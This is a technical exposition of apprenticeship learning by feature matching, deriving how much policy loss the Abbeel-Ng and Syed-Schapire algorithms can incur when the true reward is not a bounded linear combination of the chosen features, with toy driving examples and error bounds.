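# How much apprenticeship learning can lose when the true reward is not a combination of the chosen features

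## Feature matching and its guarantee when the reward is linear in the features

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by watching an expert, without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores every situation) and the program searches for behaviour with a high total score. Writing that rule is often the hard part. A driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and much else, and few drivers could say how much weight each gets. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive but could not confidently specify these weights.

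In feature matching, the designer lists the features on which the reward presumably depends, leaves their weights unknown, and looks for behaviour whose feature totals equal the expert's. This behaviour is guaranteed to have the same value as the expert's, whatever the weights are, but the guarantee depends entirely on the true reward being a weighted sum of those features.

### The setting

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward received at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1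 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The value V(π) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

The expert follows a policy π_E, and the learner observes the expert's trajectories, which are the sequences of states it visits. The goal is a small policy loss, defined as the expert's value minus the learner's, both under the true reward R*, which the learner never observes.

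The learner knows a feature map φ, which gives each state a vector of k numbers between 0 and 1. (Features of state-action pairs work just as well.) The feature span is the set of all reward functions that are weighted sums of these features. Abbeel and Ng assume that R*(s) = w*·φ(s) for some unknown weight vector w*, and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. A true reward that meets both conditions is realizable for their algorithm.

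The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features when the policy runs:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) calls the name "feature expectations" a somewhat misleading abbreviation, because the quantity is a running total over the whole future. The occupancy measure describes the same behaviour in more detail. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits a policy makes to each state-action pair. Its entries sum to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying each entry by that pair's reward and summing gives the policy's value, and using the features in place of the reward gives μ(π). The occupancy measure therefore determines the value under every reward, while the feature expectations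 reduce the measure to k numbers and determine the value only for rewards that are linear combinations of the features.

A mixed policy draws one of several policies at random at the start and then follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its component policies, so a learner can reach averages that no single deterministic policy reaches. The random draw is convenient but not strictly necessary. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2008 theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire showing that any mixed policy can be converted into one ordinary stochastic policy with the same value and feature expectations.

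In a toy example, a car drives on a three-lane road with γ = 0.9, so its total discounted time is 10 units. One feature equals 1 while the car is in the right lane, and the other equals 1 while it is off the road. The expert never leaves the road and spends 6 units in the right lane, so μ_E = (6, 0). The learner has found two policies, "always right" with feature expectations (10, 0) and "always middle" with (0, 0). If it picks "always right" with probability 0.6 and "always middle" otherwise at the start of each trip, its feature expectations are also (6, 0). With true weights of 0.4 and −0.6, expert and learner both have value 2.4. The expert may weave between lanes on every trip while the learner never changes lane, but their values are equal under any reward that is linear in these features.

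### The argument, line by line

Suppose the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations are within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, where ε is called the matching tolerance. Abbeel and Ng then argue as follows.

1. V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R*(s_t) ], by the definition of value.
2. = E[ Σ γ^t w*·φ(s_t) ], because R* = w*·φ. This is the line that uses realizability.
3. = w*·μ(π), because expectations are linear.
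4. Hence |V(π_E) − V(π)| = |w*·(μ_E − μ(π))|, by applying line 3 to both policies.
5. ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
6. ≤ ε, because the Euclidean length of w* is at most the sum of its absolute weights, which is at most 1.

The learner does not need access to w*, because the chain of inequalities holds for every allowed weight vector. In the toy case, a learner that picks "always right" with probability 0.58 has feature expectations (5.8, 0), at a distance of 0.2 from the expert's. Its value is 2.32, so it loses 0.08, which is within the bound of 0.2.

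Line 6 also relies on an assumption about the reward, the limit on the size of the weights, but this assumption is mild. If the absolute weights summed to 5, the bound would be 5ε and nothing else would change. However, if part of R* is not a weighted sum of the features, the substitution in line 2 doesn't cover that part, and every later line needs an extra error term.

### The projection algorithm

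The argument reduces the learner's task to finding a policy, mixed if necessary, whose feature expectations are close to a given point in k dimensions. Abbeel and Ng gave two procedures for this. In each round, the max-margin version uses a quadratic-programming solver to find the weights under which the expert outperforms all policies found so far by the widest margin. The projection version is simpler and was slightly faster in their tests.

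1. Start with any policy, and let the running point be its feature expectations.
2. Take as weights w the difference between μ_E and the running point. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, using any standard planning method, and then its feature expectations.
4. Draw the line through the running point and these new feature expectations, move the running point to the place on that line closest to μ_E, and go back to step 2.

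The running point is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of policies already found, so a mixed policy with those weights reproduces it. The loop makes progress because the policy from step 3 is the best available in the direction of the expert. It gets at least as far in that direction as the expert does, and so the line towards it passes nearer to μ_E than the old running point. Each pass multiplies the remaining distance by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²) as long as that distance exceeds ε. The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), and from there Abbeel and Ng obtain a limit on the number of passes of order

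k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ).

Later work made the loop faster without changing the six-line argument from matched features to matched value. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, replaced the projection in step 4 with a plain average of all the feature expectations so far, and proved that after T rounds the distance is at most √(k/T)/(1−γ), which removes the logarithm. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general procedure from 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. A variant that also takes weight away from unhelpful earlier policies needs a number of passes that grows only with log(1/ε).

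In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy loses no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

In the proof, half of ε covers sampling error and the other half covers the loop. The proof bounds the sampling error of each feature separately with Hoeffding's inequality, then combines the bounds for all k features. The formula depends on the number of features but not the number of states, which is the main attraction of the approach. The dependence on k is also a reason to keep the list of features short. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the linear assumption would hold for any reward, but k would then be the number of such pairs.

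The bound on the number of trajectories needed is very loose. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment had 128 by 128 cells, 64 features (one for each block of 16 by 16 cells) and γ = 0.99. With these numbers, ε = 1 on a scale where values reach 100, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about ten million trajectories; this calculation is not in the paper. In the experiment, a handful of trajectories brought the learner near the expert's performance. This is encouraging about sample size, but only for the realizable case, because Abbeel and Ng generated the true reward as a weighted sum of the same 64 features.

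### A promise about the policy

The argument does not assume that the expert is competent. Abbeel and Ng remark that it may help to think of π_E as optimal for R*, but they do not require it. In their second experiment, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm learned each style from that single demonstration. For the nasty style, the collision feature was on 11.7% of the time in the demonstration and 13.3% in the learned policy. The lanes matched less well, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the right lane and the learner 58%. The experiment had no true reward, so the resemblance is qualitative and policy loss could not be measured.

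The guarantee does not cover the weights either. Each w in the loop is only a direction in which the learner still differs from the expert, and the last one need not resemble w*. The learner does not have to recover w* because it needs to know the reward only as far as its choice of actions depends on it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple example in which a learner already knows that one action in a state is worse than another. More information about the rewards there may then sharpen its estimate of the reward without improving its policy.

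Apprenticeship learning is still normally presented with the linear assumption. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, assume that the true reward is a linear combination of features and derive the same bound of ε. They correctly add that matching is enough even when the recovered reward differs from the true one. Their account differs from the original in two ways. First, they limit the Euclidean length of the weights to 1, where Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of absolute weights. Their limit is sufficient for the bound, but it allows rewards as large as √k, not 1 as the textbook states. Second, they treat the expert as optimal and warn that with a suboptimal expert the max-margin step may return the trivial answer of zero weights and zero margin. That is a problem for someone who wants to recover the reward, but a useful result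 for someone who only wants a policy, because a zero margin means that some mixture of the policies already found matches the expert exactly. Research papers also keep the linear assumption. For example, *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) adopts Abbeel and Ng's set-up with the same limit on the weights.

### Syed and Schapire's game

The absolute value in line 4 limits the difference in performance in both directions. A learner that matches the nasty driver's features is therefore guaranteed to do almost as well as the driver, but it can't do much better. Syed and Schapire wanted to keep the guarantee and remove the limit on improvement, which they did by asking the designer for a little more knowledge.

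In their version, the features range from −1 to 1, and the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The designer must therefore know which sign to give each feature so that more of it is never worse, other things being equal. A feature that counts crashes, for example, needs a minus sign. The designer still doesn't know how much each feature matters.

They then set up a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, an opponent chooses the weights w, and the learner's payoff is its advantage over the expert under those weights, w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E. The game value v* is the advantage that the learner can secure against the worst allowed weights:

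v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert, so v* is positive exactly when some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature.

Syed and Schapire prove that v* ≥ 0. This needs a proof because the expert may randomise in each state, while their learner mixes only deterministic policies, so the learner may be unable to secure an advantage of 0 by copying the expert. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary decision process with a known reward. Every such process has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert.

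The game has one column for every deterministic policy, so it is too large to solve directly. Syed and Schapire instead used Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method, which works for very large games, and called the resulting algorithm MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). MWAL runs for a fixed number T of rounds.

1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Rescale the weights to sum to 1, and compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
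3. Compute that policy's feature expectations and compare them with the expert's, feature by feature.
4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power ((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and go back to step 2.

Since β is below 1 and the exponent lies between 0 and 1, a feature on which the policy outdid the expert shrinks the most, and one on which it fell behind gains in relative weight and gets more attention in the next round. At the end MWAL returns the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − δ its value satisfies

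V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

provided that T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ). Here ε′ is a third of ε when planning and estimation are exact and the trajectories are complete. Errors in any of these reduce ε′, and so does a reward outside the class.

This bound is one-sided, since it guarantees the learner a minimum value but allows that value to exceed the expert's. The number of rounds grows with log k, whereas the projection algorithm's bound grows with k log k. The sample bound also no longer has a leading factor of k, but Syed and Schapire did not claim this as an advantage because, after corresponding with Abbeel, they believed the same analysis would work for the projection algorithm.

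Their driving simulator experiments show how the extra knowledge can help. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed without caring about collisions and had 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both rates, while MWAL drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events. Without an expert (μ_E set to zero), MWAL drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

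MWAL can improve on the expert only because it is given the signs of the reward weights. If the designer is unsure of them and includes each feature together with its negative, any gain over the expert on one is an equal shortfall on the other. The game value is then zero, and Syed proved in his thesis that an optimal learner has to match the expert on every feature that appears in both forms. Fixing the signs also narrows the class of rewards that MWAL's guarantee covers, and a positive v* computed with a wrong sign need not be an improvement. The toy reward above, with its weight of −0.6 on driving off the road, is realizable for Abbeel and Ng as it stands, but for Syed and Schapire only after the designer negates that feature.

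## What it means for a reward to lie outside the class, and how the distance is measured

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states that when the true reward lies outside the assumed class, the learner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. A weaker guarantee still holds. Abbeel and Ng described a "graceful degradation", in which the learner falls behind the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation of the reward. Depending on how far the reward lies from the class, this bound may be nearly as good as the original guarantee or may guarantee nothing useful. That distance must be measured with care, because the standard measure also depends on the features' units and on parts of the reward that don't affect which policy is better.

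### Three ways to miss the class

A reward can lie outside the class because no weighted sum of the features equals it, because the weights that produce it are larger than the algorithm allows, or because one of those weights has a forbidden sign.

Suppose the toy car example again has one feature for the right lane and one for being off the road, but the driver also dislikes the left lane. Both features are 0 in the left and middle lanes, so every weighted sum gives these two lanes the same reward. The driver's reward is therefore outside the feature span, and only another feature can bring it in.

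Oversized weights are a milder problem. If the reward is 5 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, it is in the span of the features but breaks Abbeel and Ng's limit of 1 on the sum of absolute weights. Dividing the reward by 5 makes it realizable without changing the ranking of policies, and the bound in the original units is 5ε.

Syed and Schapire allow only nonnegative weights, so the toy reward, with its weight of −0.6 on driving off the road, lies outside their class. Dividing the reward by a positive number leaves that weight negative, so the designer has to negate the feature to bring the reward into the class.

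A class of rewards is therefore a list of features together with a set of allowed weights, and experimenters can alter either. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes tests of a method that estimates another agent's reward. In one condition, the true reward contains products of two different state variables, while the features are squares of single variables, which cannot produce those products under any weights. In another, the features suffice, but the experimenters fix three of the weights at wrong values, so the learner cannot reach the true reward. Fixing three weights at their *true* values does not prevent the learner from reaching it, even when those three make up about 80% of the total weight. In that case, the method still scored −141, against −153 for the baseline.

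Papers also differ in which weights they allow. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) lets each weight range from -1 to 1, and mentions two alternatives, a Euclidean length of at most 1 and nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With 64 features between 0 and 1, limiting each weight separately permits rewards as large as 64, whereas Abbeel and Ng permit at most 1. A reward can therefore be realizable in one paper but not in another that uses the same features. Newer theory keeps such limits. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, assumes a linear reward and known bounds on the lengths of both the feature vectors and the weight vector.

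*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves bounds that hold "under misspecification", which here means that no reward in the class reproduces the expert's behaviour. This differs from the true reward being outside the class, because an expert driver who cares about something the features omit may still drive exactly as some linear reward recommends. In the paper's analysis of the performance gap under an unknown reward, feature matching again gives direct control only if that reward is in the class.

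### The residual and the representation error

For any weight vector w, the residual is the part of the true reward that w·φ leaves over:

e_w(s) = R*(s) − w·φ(s).

Its size, ‖e_w‖∞, is its largest absolute value over all states. (With features of state-action pairs, the maximum runs over the pairs.) Syed and Schapire define the representation error as the smallest size that any allowed weight vector achieves:

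ε_R = min over allowed w of max over s of |R*(s) − w·φ(s)|.

Their paper uses this formula with two sets of weights. They minimise over weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 when reviewing Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and over nonnegative weights that sum to exactly 1 in their own theorem. In either case the error term in the guarantee has the form 2ε_R/(1−γ), for reasons given in the next section.

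The toy car shows how much the choice of set can matter. The true reward is 0.4 in the right lane, −0.6 off the road and 0 otherwise. Under Abbeel and Ng's limit ε_R is 0. Under Syed and Schapire's, the best available choice puts all the weight on the right-lane feature, which gives 1 where the reward is 0.4 and 0 where it is −0.6. Both errors are 0.6, so ε_R = 0.6. With γ = 0.9 the error term is then 12. No two policies differ in value by more than 10 under this reward, since the best possible total is 4 and the worst is −6, so the guarantee has become empty. Negating the off-road feature brings ε_R back to 0. (These figures, like all the arithmetic on the toy car, do not come from the papers.)

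A designer who doesn't know the signs can use Syed and Schapire's general remedy of listing every feature together with its negative and adding one feature that is always 0. Small rewards then stay realizable even though the weights must sum to exactly 1, because spare weight can go on the zero feature, or be split equally between a feature and its negative, without changing the reward. With the longer list, ε_R is no larger than under Abbeel and Ng's limit, but no improvement on the expert can be guaranteed.

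Loosening the weight limits can lower ε_R only to the distance between the reward and the span of the features. If two states have the same features but their rewards differ by d, every weighted sum gives them the same value, which is at least d/2 away from one of the two rewards. A designer can look for such pairs without knowing the weights, by asking whether the expert would care about a difference that the features do not record.

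### The scaling objection

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argued that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on a hidden assumption that the designer knows the right scale for each feature. Their example has two features, each with a true weight of about 0.71, so the weight vector has length 1. The expert's feature expectations are (0, b), with b positive, and the learner's are (−ε, b). (The paper prints 0 for the learner's second entry, but the formula that follows requires b.) The distance between them is ε, and the learner loses about 0.71ε, which is within the guarantee.

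Now let the true reward depend on rescaled features, λ₁ times the first and λ₂ times the second, while the learner's policy stays as it was. The ratio of the learner's value to the expert's becomes

1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/b,

and this falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. With ε = 0.01, b = 1 and λ₁/λ₂ = 1000, the ratio is −9.

This doesn't refute the theorem. With λ₁ = 1000 and λ₂ = 1, the weight on the first original feature is about 707, far beyond the limit that Abbeel and Ng explicitly state. They introduced that limit only to keep rewards between −1 and 1, but Neu and Szepesvári are right that it commits the designer to more than it seems to. If a feature records a distance in kilometres when the expert's reward is naturally expressed in metres, the required weight is a thousand times larger, and the same tolerance in feature expectations allows a thousand times the loss. The designer cannot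 tell from the demonstrations that this has happened. Neu and Szepesvári do make the failure look worse than necessary by using a ratio, since adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio of two values but not the difference between them.

They also compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with their own gradient methods, which adjust a reward until the resulting policy chooses actions as the expert does. The tests used 10 by 10 gridworlds with five randomly constructed features. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. The max-margin algorithm's error averaged 0.047 with the original features. Multiplying the features by a random invertible matrix, which leaves their span unchanged, raised the error to 0.070, and adding noise to the features, which can push the reward out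 of the span, raised it to 0.247. The error of their natural-gradient method stayed below 0.017 in all three conditions.

The evidence on scale is weaker than the argument. The rise from 0.047 to 0.070 is small next to the deviation of 0.148 reported for the original features. The error measure also isn't policy loss, and a learner can take different actions from the expert and still earn the same value, which is all that Abbeel and Ng promise. The noisy features produced a much larger rise, again with a wide spread, but that condition tests the features' span, not their scale.

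### Large weights or large residuals

An invented example shows exactly how the weight limit matters. Let γ = 0.9, so that discounted time totals 10 units. Feature 1 equals 0.5 in every state. Feature 2 also equals 0.5, except in one state, x, where it equals 0.51. The true reward is 1 at x and 0 elsewhere.

This reward is in the span because it equals 100(φ₂ − φ₁). The weight vector (−100, 100) has a Euclidean length of about 141, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within 0.01 loses at most 1.41 out of a possible 10.

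Suppose instead that the absolute weights may sum to at most 1. Everywhere but at x the weighted sum is half of w₁ + w₂, and at x it is larger by only 0.01w₂. Since w₂ cannot exceed 1, the sum is almost the same number at x and elsewhere, while the reward is 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. The best compromise is to get both wrong by nearly a half, with weights of about −0.005 and 0.995. That gives ε_R ≈ 0.495 and an error term of 9.9. (Under Syed and Schapire's limit the weighted sum is exactly 0.5 away from x, so ε_R is 0.5 and the error term is the full 10.)

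The policy is the same in both calculations, and so are the features and the reward. Only the analysis differs. A learner that matches features never uses w*, so whoever analyses its loss may pick any w at all, with or without regard to the official limit, and obtain

policy loss ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ε + 2‖e_w‖∞/(1−γ).

Larger weights increase the first term and can reduce the second. In the example, if the weights' absolute values can sum to at most W, the smallest possible residual is (200 − W)/402 for W between 1 and 200. With ε = 0.01, the bound is as follows.

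| Limit on the sum of absolute weights | ε_R | Weight term | Residual term | Bound on policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 9.90 | 9.91 |
| 50 | 0.373 | 0.35 | 7.46 | 7.82 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.71 | 4.98 | 5.68 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

At this tolerance, the large weights give the smaller bound. Above a tolerance of about 0.07, the small weights do, but by then every bound is close to 10 and too loose to be useful. In other problems, the best choice is in between, typically when moderate weights capture most of the reward and only some fine detail requires very large ones.

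Large weights also increase the number of demonstrated trajectories in Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which grows with 1/ε². To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with a weight vector of length 141, the learner has to match features 141 times more closely than with a vector of length 1. For k = 2 and a 5% chance of failure, this raises the number from about 1,750 trajectories to 35 million. Most of this increase is an artefact of scale. The formula treats every feature as if it could vary between 0 and 1, but feature 2 varies by only 0.01, and using its true range reduces the number to about 3,500. The designer could do better by replacing feature 2 with a feature that is 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. The span stays the same, the reward then has a weight of 1, and ε_R is 0 under either limit.

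The weights need a limit because, without one, any mismatch in features, however small, permits an arbitrarily large loss. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a related result for carrying an expert's behaviour over to a new environment. It shows that unless the set of candidate rewards is bounded, there are problems in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss. A limit on the weights is meaningful only relative to the units of the features.

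### Parts of the reward that cost nothing

Adding a constant to the reward in every state can make the residual large without changing the policy loss. If the constant is c, the value of every policy rises by c/(1−γ), so the expert and the learner gain equally.

Potential shaping has the same property. Let h be any function that gives each state a number (the potential), and add to the reward the term

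h(s) − γE[h(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the discounted total of this term is

h(s₀) − γh(s₁) + γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂) + γ²h(s₂) − …

Everything cancels except h(s₀), so the expected total is the average potential of the starting state. No policy affects this average, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes. A constant reward c is the special case in which h equals c/(1−γ) in every state.

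In the toy car, let h be 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 as before. The shaping term is −0.9 for a step that enters the right lane, 0.1 for a step that stays in it and 1 for a step that leaves it. A car that enters on one step and leaves on the next receives −0.9 and then 0.9 × 1, which cancel. A car that enters and stays for good receives 0.1 on each later step, and the discounted total of these also cancels the −0.9. Adding this term to the original reward makes ε_R at least 0.9 whatever the weight limit, because both features are 0 in the middle lane and the step from there into the right lane has a reward of −0.9. The error term is then at least 18, even though the shaping term has no effect on policy loss.

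Few other changes to a reward preserve the differences between policies' values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a converse result that if the values of all policies under two rewards differ by the same constant, then the rewards differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution matters only for rewards that depend on the next state, and it moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Changing the rewards in states that no policy can reach also has no effect on any policy's value.

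It follows that the sensible distance is the one that remains after removing these parts. In the formula for ε_R this means minimising over h as well as over w:

min over allowed w and all h of max over (s, a) of |R*(s,a) − w·φ(s,a) − h(s) + γE[h(s′)]|.

The error term 2ε_R/(1−γ) is still valid when this smaller number replaces ε_R, because the subtracted part changes the expert's and the learner's values by the same amount. For the shaped toy reward, the number is 0 under Abbeel and Ng's limit.

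The correction also affects the weights. In the invented example, feature 1 is constant, so its weight of −100 only adds −50 to the reward everywhere. Without this feature, a weight of 100 on feature 2 is enough, the bound on the loss drops from 1.41 to 1, and the residual term in the table's third row falls from 4.98 to 0. (With a limit of 1, removing constants still leaves 0.495.) Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study changes to the weights that don't affect behaviour in general, for experts who randomise their actions to some degree. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a certain fixed subspace, which the analysis can factor out. Villin and colleagues trace these changes to potential shaping and unreachable states.

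Research on comparing reward functions reached the same view of distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that first converts both rewards to a standard form in which shaping has no effect. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that also remove the effect of S′-redistribution. One of its standard forms is easy to compute. It uses the value function V^π of any policy π under the reward, and replaces the reward of each action with its expectation minus V^π(s) plus γE[V^π(s′)]. The result is the advantage of taking that action once over following π throughout. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a distance built on this form had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

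Both distances also divide out the scale of a reward, since doubling a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A bound on policy loss can't discard scale, because doubling the reward doubles the loss. Skalse and colleagues therefore multiply scale back into their bound, measuring it by the gap between the highest and lowest values that any policy attains. They prove that this gap is a legitimate measure of size once the free parts are gone. For a residual, the gap is zero exactly when the residual is harmless, has the same units as policy loss, and never exceeds 2‖e_w‖∞/(1−γ). Computing it means solving two planning problems, one that maximises the residual's total and one that minimises it. This requires knowing the residual, and hence the true reward, so in practice a designer can only argue for an upper limit on the gap.

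## The error term that an unrepresented reward adds to the guarantee

Abbeel and Ng remarked, without proof, that the learner's performance degrades gracefully, with a shortfall of O(‖e‖∞), or at most a constant times the size of the residual. The constant is 2/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9 and 2,000 for γ = 0.999, so a residual that seems negligible next to a single reward can cause a large loss over a long task.

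### Deriving the bound

Let d_π(s,a) be the occupancy measure of a policy π, and d_E(s,a) the expert's. For any weights w, let e be the true reward minus the combination of features weighted by w.

1. R*(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + e(s,a), by the definition of the residual.
2. V(π) = w·μ(π) + Σ d_π(s,a) e(s,a), because a policy's value is the sum of all rewards weighted by its occupancy measure.
3. V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + Σ (d_E − d_π) e, by applying line 2 to both policies.
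4. The feature term is at most ‖w‖₂ · ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, exactly as when the reward is linear.
5. The residual term is at most ‖e‖∞ · ‖d_E − d_π‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all state-action pairs.
6. ‖d_E − d_π‖₁ ≤ 2/(1−γ), because the entries of each occupancy measure are nonnegative and sum to 1/(1−γ).

Putting these together gives the bound already used to compare large and small weights:

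policy loss ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ε + 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ),

and with the best weights that Abbeel and Ng allow, the right-hand side is at most ε + 2ε_R/(1−γ). The horizon comes in because the same error can recur at every step. The 2 comes in because w·φ may be too low in the states that the expert visits and too high in the states that the learner visits.

Abbeel and Ng's O(‖e‖∞) is correct if γ is treated as a constant. Readers can easily miss that it omits a factor of 1/(1−γ), because the theorems on the numbers of iterations and trajectories show every factor of 1−γ. Multiplying all values by 1−γ would remove the omitted factor. Abbeel and Ng rescaled feature expectations this way for one plot, but their theorems use unscaled sums. Syed and Schapire repeated the O(ε_R) when they summarised the projection algorithm, and wrote out the horizon factor only in the theorem about their own algorithm.

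### Counting only the time spent differently

Line 6 assumes the worst, which is that the expert and the learner never do the same thing in the same state. Stopping at line 5 gives a sharper bound that neither paper states:

policy loss ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ε + ‖e‖∞ · ‖d_E − d_π‖₁.

The distance ‖d_E − d_π‖₁ is twice the amount of discounted time that the two policies spend differently. If they agree for 90% of the discounted time, the residual term is a tenth of its worst case. For rewards that depend only on the state, the distance is at most 2γ/(1−γ) instead of 2/(1−γ), because both policies start from the same distribution over states, so the first step adds nothing to the distance.

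In the example of the toy-car driver who also dislikes the left lane, suppose the reward there is −0.2. The features don't cover that lane, so ε_R = 0.2, and with γ = 0.9 the worst-case term is 4. Suppose also that the expert spends 6 units of time in the right lane, 3 in the middle and 1 in the left, while the learner spends 6, 1 and 3. Their features match exactly, but their times differ by 2 units in the middle lane and 2 in the left, so the distance is 4 and the sharper bound is 0.8. The actual loss is 0.4. Adding a constant 0.1 to the residual makes it −0.1 in the left lane and 0.1 elsewhere, which lowers the bound to the actual loss of 0.4.

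A designer can estimate this distance without knowing the reward, but doing so takes far more data than estimating feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld has 65,536 state-action pairs, and a handful of trajectories visits only a small share of them. In practice, the sharper bound is probably most useful as a qualitative guide. Errors in the reward of a situation do not add to the loss if the expert and the learner spend equal time in that situation, including when neither ever reaches it.

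### Syed and Schapire's theorem with all its errors

The numbers of rounds and trajectories that MWAL needs for its guarantee, V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε, are both proportional to 1/ε′². With every source of error included, the formula for ε′ is

ε′ = [ ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ)) ] / 3.

- ε_P is the planning error. In each round, the computed policy may fall short of the best policy for that round's reward by this amount.
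- ε_F is the largest error in any single feature expectation when the algorithm evaluates one of its own policies.
- ε_H is the truncation error, which arises because real trajectories end. A length of (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ))) steps is enough. For γ = 0.99 and ε_H = 0.01, that is about 921 steps.
- ε_R is the representation error under Syed and Schapire's limit on the weights.

Only ε_R is multiplied by a horizon factor, because it is an error in the reward of a single step, while the other three are already errors in discounted totals.

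The full proof in Syed's thesis accounts for each coefficient. It starts from the game value v* and works towards the learner's real advantage over the expert. Replacing the expert's true feature expectations with the estimate from m truncated trajectories adds an error of ε′ + ε_H. Imperfect planning adds ε_P, and using estimates of the learner's feature expectations adds ε_F. Multiplicative weights then guarantee that the opponent's changing weights did nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed weights, and the difference adds another ε′. Converting both kinds of estimate back to the true quantities adds ε_F and ε′ + ε_H a second time. The total therefore includes three ε′ terms, which explains the division by 3.

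So far, the proof has not used the true reward. It has shown that for every allowed w, the learner's advantage w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E is at least v* minus the accumulated errors. Syed then picks w*, the allowed weights closest to the true reward, and shows that any policy's true value differs from w*·μ by at most ε_R/(1−γ), because each step contributes an error of at most ε_R. Applying this bound to both the learner and the expert adds an error term of 2ε_R/(1−γ).

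MWAL is less flexible than feature matching at this last step. The analysis of feature matching can use any w, but MWAL guarantees its advantage only for the allowed weights, so w* must be one of them.

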